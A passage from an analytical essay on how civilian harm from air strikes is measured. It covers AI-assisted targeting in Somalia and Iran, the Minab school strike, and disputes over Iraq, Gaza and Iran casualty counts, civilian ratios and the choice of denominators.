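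Part of the reporters' finding, that official reviews missed a great deal, has held up well. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) later drew on the Pentagon's own civilian casualty files and described flawed intelligence, faulty targeting and very little accountability.

The measured share of strikes that harm civilians also depends on which strikes get recorded. HRA found that 77 per cent of the 6,324 incidents it documented in Iran in 2026 involved civilian harm or damage to civilian objects. HRA learns of attacks from media reports and from people in its network, and a bomb on a remote missile bunker leaves few witnesses. Its incidents contain 12,798 separate attacks, while the two air forces claimed about 17,000 targets, many of them hit more than once. The attacks it missed probably harmed fewer civilians, which would make the share for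 all strikes lower than 77 per cent.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Only one published study compares civilian harm before and after the arrival of an AI targeting tool. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept with Airwars, covers Somalia, where American forces have attacked the militant group al-Shabaab for nearly two decades. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, reached an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that the US military declared or that others attributed to it. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), gives the figures.

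| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |

Deaths roughly tripled, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 extra deaths, about 35 come from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from the higher rate per strike.

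Strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine to more than 30. They killed about 2.7 civilians each before Maven and about 2.5 after, so the rate per strike rose because a larger share of strikes hit civilians. Worse identification of targets could explain this, but so could a military that had become more willing to strike in doubtful cases.

The numbers are small, so even if the underlying risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap as wide as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear by chance roughly one time in four. The evidence for a rise in the total is much stronger than the evidence for a rise in the rate.

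Other things changed too. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Strikes had also begun to increase before the software came. The Geographical Imaginations blog post *Killing cities* quotes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's finding that American strikes in Somalia doubled in 2017, a year in which Maven was there for at most a few weeks.

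Shabibi acknowledges these other causes, and writes that working out AI's part in civilian harm across enough cases is "nigh impossible" when the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article's headline implies a stronger conclusion. We can't tell from the data whether Maven caused any of the 54 extra deaths, since looser rules and faster target-finding could each have made the other more harmful. Maven could even have prevented some deaths that the new rules would otherwise have led to.

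The study provides stronger evidence against the opposite claim, that AI targeting protected civilians in Somalia. There were 2.4 times as many strikes, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by nearly 60 per cent, to about 0.16, to keep deaths at 25, but the rate rose. Palantir, which took on the Maven work after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Its published reply gave no harm rate for any period or place. Palantir also joined the programme after December 2017, so it can't speak for the first version of the software used in Somalia.

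Airwars has revised its counts over time. An earlier summary said American forces had killed at least 71 civilians in Somalia in the 13 years from 2007, but Airwars now gives a minimum of 79 for just two of those years. It must have found more deaths or changed what counts towards the minimum. If the revisions added more deaths to one period than to the other, they also changed the comparison between the two.

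The US military's own figures would give a very different result. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, admitted only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, from hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade. On that count, civilian deaths went from none before Maven to two after, and fewer than 2 per cent of the later strikes killed a civilian. The counts of two and 79 deaths differ mostly because each side has its own way of counting the dead and deciding who was a civilian.

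Nobody can now repeat the comparison with official figures. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command still publishes the number of strikes, so the denominator is available but the numerator is missing.

### One strike on a school in Minab

Averages per target don't show how unevenly deaths are distributed across targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, 120 of them children. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, reports at least 175 dead, and the joint brief by HRA and Airwars counts at least 168 children alone. Even using the lowest count, 156, this one target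 out of about 17,000 accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the civilian deaths that HRA documented in the whole war.

If the school had been the only mistake among the 1,000 or more targets that American forces struck that day, the military could have claimed that 99.9 per cent were correct. It was probably not the only one. On the same day a missile hit a sports hall in Lamerd County, reportedly killing 21 civilians, and a BBC analysis of satellite images found no clear damage to the military base next door. Deaths in the Yemen campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets, were also concentrated in a few attacks. The Pentagon has accepted killing 80 people at a port and 68 at a detention centre, about two thirds of the deaths that Airwars recorded in the campaign.

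A rate that depends on a few very deadly strikes is unstable, because it could stay very low for weeks and then double in a morning. Airwars therefore also counts individual strikes that reportedly killed ten or more civilians. It found at least 12 in Iran between 28 February and 20 March, more than one every two days. In eight years of bombing in Iraq and Syria, it found fewer than 260, or about one every 11 days.

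The Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab in late November, but journalists have reported much of what went wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times account of the investigation. The military's records listed the school as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times and never corrected the entry. HRA and Airwars point out that anyone could have identified it as a school since at least 2016.

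AI's role in this is disputed. Anthropic's Claude model, running inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Crootof, a law professor, argues that whether AI was involved is irrelevant, because the Pentagon used a deeply flawed targeting process and had dismantled the staff and policies meant to prevent such mistakes. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, agree that the faulty intelligence came first, but argue that AI then helped turn it into an attack with unprecedented speed and left people fewer chances to catch the error.

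Both accounts can be right about the total. If a fixed share of the records fail to show a school or clinic at the site, staff who approve ten times as many targets will hit ten times as many schools and clinics, even if the software makes no mistakes of its own.

It is harder to establish whether AI also raised the rate at Minab by leaving less time to check. CSIS notes that American forces began the war working from CENTCOM's long-standing target list, and HRA and Airwars add that planners should have had weeks or months to prepare first-day strikes. If so, haste on the day can't be the main explanation, and Crootof's case looks stronger. It would look weaker if the investigation showed that staff skipped a check because the software had already ranked the target. The Decoder reports that the process for checking the intelligence behind a target is optional, and that it is unclear whether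 anyone used it for this target.

### The law judges one attack at a time

The legal duties on proportionality and verification apply to each attack separately, so a military lawyer would not start from any of these averages. The main treaty rule on proportionality, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Commanders must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, a duty that Woodcock and Dorsey apply to the outdated Minab record.

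Two invented campaigns show why the unit matters. In one, an air force carries out 100 attacks on command posts, and each kills one civilian. In the other, 99 attacks kill no civilians and one, on a single junior fighter, kills 100. Both average one civilian death per attack. Every attack in the first campaign might be lawful, depending on the military value of each command post. The attack that killed 100 civilians to hit one junior fighter would be very hard to defend, even though the other 99 attacks in that campaign killed none.

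Legality also depends on what the commander expected, or should have expected, so a harm rate, which counts only results, can't by itself show whether a strike was lawful. A strike can be unlawful even if it kills nobody, for example if the commander thought the building was full of families and bombed it for a trivial gain. If nobody could reasonably have known that civilians were there, a strike that kills many of them can be lawful.

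What counts as one attack is also open to some argument. When Britain and several other NATO states ratified the treaty, they declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. A government that treats a night of 85 strikes as a single attack can weigh the deaths in one house against the military advantage expected from the whole night.

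Rates still have a legal use because they affect what harm commanders should expect. If a military's own records showed that one in five strikes of a certain kind killed civilians, a commander ordering another could hardly claim to have expected no harm. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that the analysts' warnings that the target database was out of date made further errors foreseeable.

### Strikes that nobody can match to the software

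Calculating a harm rate for AI-assisted strikes requires counting both the strikes that used AI and the civilians who died in them. A death in Iraq shows how hard it is to get even one of these counts. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

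When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the death, a CENTCOM spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The denominator is 85 and the numerator is either zero or one, so the rate is either zero or about 1.2 per cent of targets.

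Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. AI's role may come to light years later, if at all. During the 2019 raid in Barisha, Syria, on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, a farm worker named Barakat. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book *Project Maven*. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, so the attack on his car would add one to the denominator of an official harm rate for AI-assisted strikes and nothing to the numerator.

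Labelling AI's contribution is not technically difficult. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the American agency that runs Maven, said in 2025 that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If such a label had stayed with the target through approval, attack and the later review of civilian harm, CENTCOM could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

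The label would become less useful each year, though, as fewer strikes are made without AI. Once nearly every target passes through Maven, there would be no group of ordinary strikes from the same war to compare with the AI-assisted ones. The baseline would have to come from an older war with different rules of engagement and different targets, the same problem Shabibi had in Somalia. Larry Lewis, who advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. He said a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

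## Deaths as the unit: counting the dead and deciding who was a civilian

The numerator of a harm rate for an air campaign depends on judging how many people died and which of them were civilians. In Somalia, the gap between the American military's count and Airwars' was far larger than any plausible difference between an old targeting process and an AI-assisted one. Comparing the two processes is therefore of little use unless the same people counted the dead in the same way.

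### Four ways to count

Casualty recorders document deaths one at a time, from news reports, witnesses, funeral notices and hospital records. They include only deaths they have evidence for, so their totals are minimums. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iranian state media reported 167 dead children, and officials later changed this to 120 children and 47 staff and parents. The Kurdish human rights group Hengaw had confirmed the identities of 58 victims, 48 of them children, when it published *At least 7,300 killed in first 34 days of war* (2026). Recorders miss deaths that nobody reports, such as when a whole family is killed and no neighbours are left to report it. They are also more likely to hear of one market bombing that kills fifty people than of fifty shootings that kill one person each.

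Official lists of the dead depend on the authorities' own records. Gaza's Health Ministry collects deaths from hospitals and an online form, so it can miss anyone whose body is still under a collapsed building and whose relatives are dead or have no internet. Its lists of names are also shorter than its published totals. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict*, a study that matched the ministry's names to UN refugee records, counts 28,185 people on the list of 30 June 2024. The ministry's total for that date was 37,877, about a third more.

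*Israeli Analysis Affirms Gaza Health Ministry's Official Palestinian Death Count* (2026) reports that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz later examined a list of nearly 70,000 names, and that one expert put the discrepancies at about 1 per cent. Like the 90 per cent accuracy reported for Lavender, that figure covers only the people listed, so it doesn't measure how many the ministry left off.

Capture–recapture estimates the number missing from every list by measuring how far the lists overlap. Biologists use the method to count fish, by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. With two lists of the dead, the formula is:

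total deaths = (deaths on list A × deaths on list B) ÷ deaths on both lists

Suppose list A has the names of 60 of the dead, list B has 50, and 30 names are on both. List A includes 30 of the 50 people on list B, or 60 per cent. If it also includes 60 per cent of all the dead, its 60 names imply 100 deaths. The two lists together have 80 different names, so 20 of the dead would be on neither.

The formula works only if a person's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether they are on the other. In a war it usually does. Suppose 100 people die, half in a town with a hospital and internet access and half in a besieged district. Each list independently records 80 per cent of the deaths in the town and 20 per cent of those in the district. Each then has 50 names, with 34 on both, and the formula gives about 74 deaths instead of 100. Poor matching can make the estimate too high. If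 clerks in the first example missed 5 of the 30 shared names because the spellings differed, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120. A third list lets statisticians allow for some dependence between lists, but several different models may then fit the data and give different totals.

In a household survey, interviewers visit a sample of homes, ask residents who lived there before the war and who has since died, and scale up the number of deaths to the whole population. If a sample of 1,000 people represents a population of one million and 20 of them died, the simplest estimate is 20,000 deaths.

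Statisticians then apply weights, because samples rarely match the population. If men make up 60 per cent of the sample but half the population, each man counts as 0.83 of a person and each woman as 1.25. If 16 of the 20 dead were men, weighting lowers the estimate to about 18,300. The confidence interval reflects chance in who was sampled. With only 20 deaths, the 95 per cent interval around the unweighted estimate runs from about 11,000 to 29,000. The interval would be wider if interviewers visited neighbouring homes, since one bomb can kill people in several of them.

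Surveys miss households in which everyone died, and they depend on survivors' memories. They can also count a death twice if two related households report it. The confidence interval doesn't account for any of these errors.

### The argument over Iraq

Casualty recording and two household surveys gave very different death totals after the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Iraq Body Count, a small group founded that year, recorded violent civilian deaths, mostly from press reports. A team led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University published a household survey in The Lancet in October 2006. Iraqi government agencies and the World Health Organization published the much larger Iraq Family Health Survey in the New England Journal of Medicine in January 2008.

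| Source, for March 2003 to mid-2006 | What it counted | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Reported violent deaths of civilians | about 47,700 | none |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | Violent deaths | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
| Lancet survey | Violent deaths | 601,000 | 426,000–794,000 |
| Lancet survey | Excess deaths from all causes | 655,000 | 393,000–943,000 |

The estimates differ partly because the groups set out to count different deaths. Iraq Body Count left out fighters, while the surveys counted anyone who died violently. The 655,000 figure is for excess deaths, those above the number expected at the pre-invasion death rate, so it includes some deaths from illness. People often compared it with the 151,000 figure, which covers only violent deaths. But even the two surveys' estimates of violent deaths, which cover almost the same thing, differ by a factor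 of four.

Burnham's interviewers visited 1,849 households in 47 clusters and were told of 300 violent deaths after the invasion, so each reported death represented about 2,000 deaths in the estimate. A small sample widens the confidence interval but does not necessarily raise the estimate. The economist Michael Spagat, the physicist Neil Johnson and their colleagues argued that the choice of homes had raised it.

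According to the published method, interviewers picked a main street at random, then a street crossing it, and then 40 neighbouring homes. Families on back streets that met no main road could not be selected, and markets, patrols and car bombs tend to be on main roads. If a fifth of a city's families lived near main roads and lost 3 per cent of their members, while the rest lost 1 per cent, the true death rate would be 1.4 per cent, but a sample of only the main-road families would give 3 per cent. With the values the critics thought plausible for Iraq, the survey would have overestimated deaths about threefold.

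Burnham's team replied that interviewers had also included streets that did not cross a main road, a detail missing from the published description. The objection is also weaker for people who died far from home, since a man shot at a checkpoint across the city was at risk whichever street his family lived on. Iraq Body Count separately objected that the survey implied about 1,000 violent deaths a day in the first half of 2006, fewer than a tenth of which appeared in public records. Families had shown interviewers death certificates for most of the deaths, so officials would have had to issue around half a million certificates that appeared in no central record. The survey's defenders answered that the war had wrecked the country's record-keeping.

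The larger survey had problems too. Its teams interviewed 9,345 households but couldn't reach about a tenth of their planned clusters because of the danger, and filled the gaps with ratios from Iraq Body Count. They also raised the violent death rate from 1.09 to 1.67 per 1,000 people a year to allow for deaths that families didn't report, so about a third of the 151,000 deaths come from that adjustment. Les Roberts, one of Burnham's co-authors, argued that Iraqis might hide a killing from interviewers who worked for the government. After the invasion, the survey's unadjusted death rate from all causes rose from 3.17 to 6.01 per 1,000 people a year, which implies very roughly 250,000 excess deaths.

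In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic details of the survey's method. A 2013 survey, by a team that again included Burnham, estimated 405,000 excess deaths from 2003 to mid-2011, with an interval of 48,000 to 751,000. About 60 per cent of those deaths were violent. That is far fewer violent deaths over eight years than the 2006 survey estimated for just over three, so the 2006 figure of 601,000 was probably much too high. The estimate of 151,000 may still be too low.

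### Gaza by two methods

Spagat later led his own survey in Gaza and had to answer much the same criticism. Before that survey appeared, *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) had used capture–recapture on three lists: the ministry's hospital records, its online form, and obituaries on social media. It estimated 64,260 deaths from injury by 30 June 2024 (95 per cent interval 55,298 to 78,525), against 37,877 in the official count. LSHTM, the London university whose researchers led the work, points out that the estimate leaves out deaths from hunger, disease and lack of medical care.

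Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, point out that the estimate was not fully independent of the ministry, because two of the three lists came from it. They also note that plausible models of the same data gave intervals from about 47,000 to 88,000 deaths. Even the bottom of that range is 9,600 above the official count.

Spagat and colleagues estimated deaths from a household survey, without using ministry records. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households and listed the 9,729 people who had lived in them on 6 October 2023. Families reported 393 violent deaths. After weighting the sample by age, sex, household size, home district and type of dwelling, the team estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The unweighted estimate was 85,200, because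 the sample had too many men and small households. The ministry's figure for the same period was about 49,090. The team also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, 8,540 more than the 7,716 expected without a war.

Each reported violent death stands for about 190 in the estimate, so a few unusual teams of interviewers can change it a lot. One team reported 100 of the 393 violent deaths. When Spagat and colleagues left that team out, the estimate fell to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100, still above the official count. They found that the team had worked in three areas where shelters gave priority to bereaved families and in five heavily attacked areas. They kept its data.

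The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin re-examined the data and published their criticism in June 2026. Eyal (2026), in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, reports that they found interviewers had mostly visited homes along main roads and almost none on side streets. Spagat made nearly the same objection about Iraq. Steigman (2026), in *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, adds that sampling areas overlapped and that split families might have reported the same death twice. Spagat and colleagues had tried to prevent double counting by telling families to name only people who lived with them on 6 October.

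Zlochin says in The Jewish Chronicle that the team that recorded the most deaths did about 8 per cent of the interviews and recorded an average household of 3.7 people, against 5.5 in Gaza as a whole. A second team recorded 2.8 people per household and about twice the mortality of the rest. Leaving out both teams cuts the estimate by more than a fifth, which Zlochin says brings it within the margin of error of the official count.

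Deaths in an air war are concentrated in a few places, and a fair sample should include some of them, so leaving out the deadliest clusters isn't a neutral correction. The small households are harder to explain. The interviewers recorded households as they stood before the war, so the deaths can't have shrunk them. Perhaps some families left living relatives off the list, which would reduce the denominator. If a household of 5.5 people were recorded as 3.7, its death rate would rise by about half. That would explain only part of the excess, since the team found about three times its share of the deaths.

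Other errors lower the estimate. Interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, though they did interview families displaced from those areas. They couldn't interview households with no survivors, and the estimate counts about 12,200 missing people as alive. The criticism of the survey doesn't apply to the capture–recapture estimate, which used none of the survey's interviews. A substantial undercount therefore looks very likely, though its size is less certain than the close agreement between the two studies suggests.

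The Gaza health ministry's count has meanwhile become less controversial. In January, Reuters (2026), citing Israeli media, reported that the Israeli military had accepted a toll of around 70,000. A military spokesperson then said such reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*. AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026) reported that the ministry's count had passed 73,000 by June 2026. That was still below the survey's estimate for 17 months earlier.

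### "35 per cent missing" or "53 per cent higher"

The gap between the official count and each estimate is about 26,000 deaths. As a percentage, it depends on the divisor.

| | Capture–recapture, to June 2024 | Survey, to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Estimate | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| Gap | 26,383 | 26,110 |
| Gap ÷ estimate (share of deaths missing) | 41% | 35% |
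| Gap ÷ official count (how much higher the estimate is) | 70% | 53% |

Many reports combined the percentage from one row with the wording of the other. Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza 'exceptionally high' and under-reported* reproduces The Lancet's press release, which called 64,260 "41% higher" than the official figure. A news story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald described the same gap both as an undercount of 41 per cent and as an estimate 41 per cent higher. Middle East Eye put the survey's toll a third higher than the official one, while Newser's *Gaza Deaths Exceed Health Ministry Estimate—by a Lot*, citing Al Jazeera, gave 50 per cent, which is about right. Adding 41 per cent to 37,877 gives about 53,400 deaths, nearly 11,000 fewer than the estimate of 64,260.

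Researchers make the same mistake. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* (Incardona, Bellerba and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct for the undercount that Jamaluddine and colleagues had found by adding 40 per cent to 23,595 recorded adult deaths, which gave 33,033. If 40 per cent of deaths are missing, the recorded deaths are 60 per cent of the total, so the correct figure is 23,595 ÷ 0.6, or about 39,300.

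Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, divide reported deaths by the share of deaths recorded. The UN figures they use give 45,541 reported deaths in Gaza from the start of the war to the end of 2024. That means about 77,200 deaths if the ministry recorded 59 per cent of them, and 70,100 if it recorded 65 per cent. Their model uses a range of possible shares, so the death rates reflect uncertainty about the undercount.

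### Eleven health workers

Incardona and colleagues studied whether health workers in Gaza faced more danger than other adults. They measured relative risk, the death rate among health workers divided by the death rate among all adults. A value of 1 means equal risk.

In the first week of the war, the ministry reported 1,350 adult deaths in an adult population of 1,327,019, or about one per 1,000. Eleven health workers died. Their death rate depends on how many health workers there were, and the researchers tried three figures.

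| Health workers assumed | Number | Relative risk, 7–14 October 2023 (11 deaths) | Relative risk to 30 April 2024 (491 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in 2020 | 17,109 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Employed | 7,065 | 1.53 | 3.72 |
| At work during the war (30% of those registered) | 5,133 | 2.10 | 5.00 |

Health workers appear safer than their neighbours in the first week if the register is the denominator (a ratio of 0.64), but they appear to face twice the risk if the smallest workforce is used (2.10). Eleven deaths are too few for a firm conclusion, whichever denominator is right. The 95 per cent intervals for 0.64 (0.35 to 1.15) and 1.53 (0.85 to 2.77) both include equal risk, and only the interval for 2.10 excludes it.

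The denominator must cover the same people as the numerator. For measuring the danger of working in a hospital, 5,133 is the closest figure, but then the numerator should include only deaths among people still at work. Counting a registered nurse who had stopped working and died at home would inflate the rate, because that nurse would not be in the denominator. The 30 per cent is also uncertain, since it comes from a newspaper article published on 25 October, after the week in question.

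By the end of April the choice mattered less. The three results still differed by a factor of more than three, but every one showed a higher risk for health workers. (Incardona and colleagues' mistaken correction matters more here. With employed staff as the denominator, it lowers the relative risk from 3.72 to 2.68, and the proper correction would lower it to about 2.2.)

The comparison group also changes the relative risk. Journalists in the first week had 5.66 times the risk of death of all adults but 4.21 times that of adult men, who were dying at a higher rate than women. Even when the workforce is well chosen, a higher death rate doesn't show that the work caused the deaths, since 58 of the 105 journalists who died by the end of April died at home.

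### Civilians as a share of the dead

Militaries and their critics often compare counts of the dead with each other instead of using population figures. The civilian share is civilians killed divided by all people killed. The civilian ratio is civilians killed divided by combatants killed. Both divide by a number of deaths rather than a measure of exposure, such as residents or strikes. The table uses invented figures.

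| | Civilians killed | Combatants killed | Ratio | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 800 | 200 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Same deaths, with 100 police officers counted as combatants | 700 | 300 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| First count, plus 200 more combatants killed | 800 | 400 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Reclassifying the police officers moves 100 people from the numerator to the denominator. The civilian total falls by an eighth and the ratio by more than 40 per cent, although the same people died. In the last row, the ratio halves because the army killed more combatants along with the same 800 civilians, so a commander can improve the ratio without sparing anyone.

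People often disagree about whether to count police as civilians. Under the laws of war, police are normally civilians unless they take part in the fighting, and Iraq Body Count included them in its civilian count. Lavender reportedly flagged some police officers as militants, so a count that relied on its labels would exclude them from the civilian dead.

Targeting mistakes can also improve the reported ratio. If an army records everyone it meant to hit as a militant, it counts a civilian whom software marked by mistake as a militant when he dies. In the earlier example, 100 people were marked, 10 of them by mistake, and five bystanders were killed alongside each. The army would report 500 civilians and 100 militants, or 5 to 1. The correct figures are 510 and 90, or 5.7 to 1.

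### Israel's public claims and its database

In December 2023, when the death toll in Gaza was about 16,000, an Israeli military spokesperson told CNN that Israel had killed two civilians for every militant, and called the ratio "tremendously positive". In May 2024, with the toll at 35,000, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the ratio was closer to one to one, which would mean about 17,500 dead militants.

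+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian published in August 2025, gives a much lower number. It describes a classified military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom Israel considered members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. The Health Ministry's toll was 53,000 at the time.

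| Militants killed, out of 53,000 dead | Civilian share | Civilians per militant |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (certain) | 86% | 6.2 |
| 8,900 (certain and probable) | 83% | 5.0 |
| 20,000 (claimed by the army's chief of staff, January 2025) | 62% | 1.7 |
| 26,500 (needed for one to one) | 50% | 1.0 |

The army's public count of dead militants was 13,000 in February 2024, 12,000 a week later, 17,000 in August and 14,000 in October. Intelligence sources said some of the higher figures came from an older tally that had no names and relied on commanders' reports from the field. A battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, but an officer said all but two were unarmed. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," another source said. Because the army treated the number of dead militants as a measure of success, commanders had a reason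 to inflate it.

In its July reply, the military described its count as a complex intelligence process and did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, it said the figures were incorrect and did not match its systems, but gave no alternative figures. It also confirmed that the database exists.

The 83 per cent figure has its own weakness, because it relies on a minimum count of militants. Like casualty recording, the database lists each certain death with a name and a piece of intelligence, so it leaves out militants whom the army couldn't identify and Gazans who fought without belonging to either group. Comparing that minimum with a fuller count of all the dead makes the civilian share look too high. But the Health Ministry's total is also too low, which makes the share look lower. If the true number of militants were double the database's,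 at 17,800, the civilian share would be 66 per cent of the official toll. If the ministry had also missed 35 per cent of deaths, it would be 78 per cent.

The household survey by Spagat and colleagues provides a separate check. It estimated that women, children and people over 64 made up 56 per cent of violent deaths. Even if all the men aged 18 to 64 who died violently, and nobody else, were militants, about 1.3 civilians would have died per militant. The survey also estimated that 32,900 men and 16,600 women aged 18 to 64 died. Gaza had about as many adult men as women, so if civilian men had died at the same rate as women, the surplus of 16,300 men would be militants, about 22 per cent of the dead. That is probably too high, because civilian men are more likely to be out looking for food or digging for survivors, and soldiers are more likely to take them for militants. The survey makes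 a ratio of one civilian per militant very hard to believe, but it is consistent with somewhat more militant deaths than the database listed.

Reporters have trouble with these ratios too. Shortly before the October 2025 ceasefire, the Israeli military claimed to have killed at least 22,000 combatants. The Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry's estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* compared that with a toll of 71,667 and concluded that more than three civilians had died for each militant. The article seems to have divided the total toll by the number of militants. Subtracting the militants from the toll first gives about 2.3 civilians per militant.

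The civilian share also depends on the period and the area. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses data from ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, for the months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. Its ratio equals 94 per cent, higher than either figure from the database for the war as a whole. A researcher at the Uppsala Conflict Data Programme told +972 Magazine that similar shares are very rare across a whole war but easier to find in a single city or battle. Gaza is small and mostly urban, so it is arguably fairer to compare it with a besieged city than with a country.

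### Iran: 13 per cent or 47 per cent

Estimates of the civilian share of deaths in the 2026 war on Iran range from 13 to 47 per cent, depending on who counted. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) gives the lowest share. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports the Iranian government's total of 3,468 dead. *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign* gives the full breakdown from HRANA, the activists' news agency.

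| Source | Civilians | Military | Not identified | Civilian share of all killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hengaw | 1,030 | 6,620 | – | 13% |
| Iran's government | 1,460 | 2,008 | – | 42% |
| HRANA | 1,701 | 1,221 | 714 | 47% |

The three counts differ far more on soldiers than on civilians. HRANA counted 1.7 times as many civilian deaths as Hengaw, while Hengaw counted more than five times as many military deaths as HRANA. Hengaw accuses the Iranian authorities of systematically hiding military losses, and says it confirmed at least 1,630 military and security deaths in four western provinces, more than HRANA found in the whole country. HRANA, with its two-source rule, may have missed most of the soldiers. Combining HRANA's civilian count with Hengaw's military count would give a civilian share of 20 per cent.

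Hengaw's military column may also include people who were not in the military. Hengaw's *6,530 killed, including 640 civilians, in first 25 days of Iran war* (2026) describes everyone who was not a civilian as "military and government forces", and it lists police stations and judicial institutions among the targets. If that column includes court clerks killed at work, the civilian share is too low.

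Hengaw published running totals of deaths during the war, including one for the first 14 days (*War toll reaches 4,900 in two weeks, including 480 civilians*, 2026). Subtracting each total from the next gives the deaths in each later period.

| Days of the war | All killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share | Civilians killed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 4,900 | 480 | 10% | 34 |
| 15–25 | 1,630 | 160 | 10% | 15 |
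| 26–34 | 770 | 250 | 32% | 28 |
| 35–40 | 350 | 140 | 40% | about 25 |

Hengaw added deaths as it confirmed them, so some civilians may appear later than they died. If its counts are taken at face value, the civilian share of deaths quadrupled between the first two weeks and the last few days, even though fewer civilians were dying each day. The share rose because military deaths fell much faster, from more than 300 a day to about 40. The first two weeks had the lowest civilian share but were also the deadliest period for civilians.

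## How medicine and public health choose their units

Hospitals also divide the harm they cause by a measure of exposure, and the measure they usually choose can make a successful safety programme look like a failure. Medical researchers have argued about denominators for decades, and in several of these arguments they have published the rate under both of the disputed units.

### Infections per catheter-day

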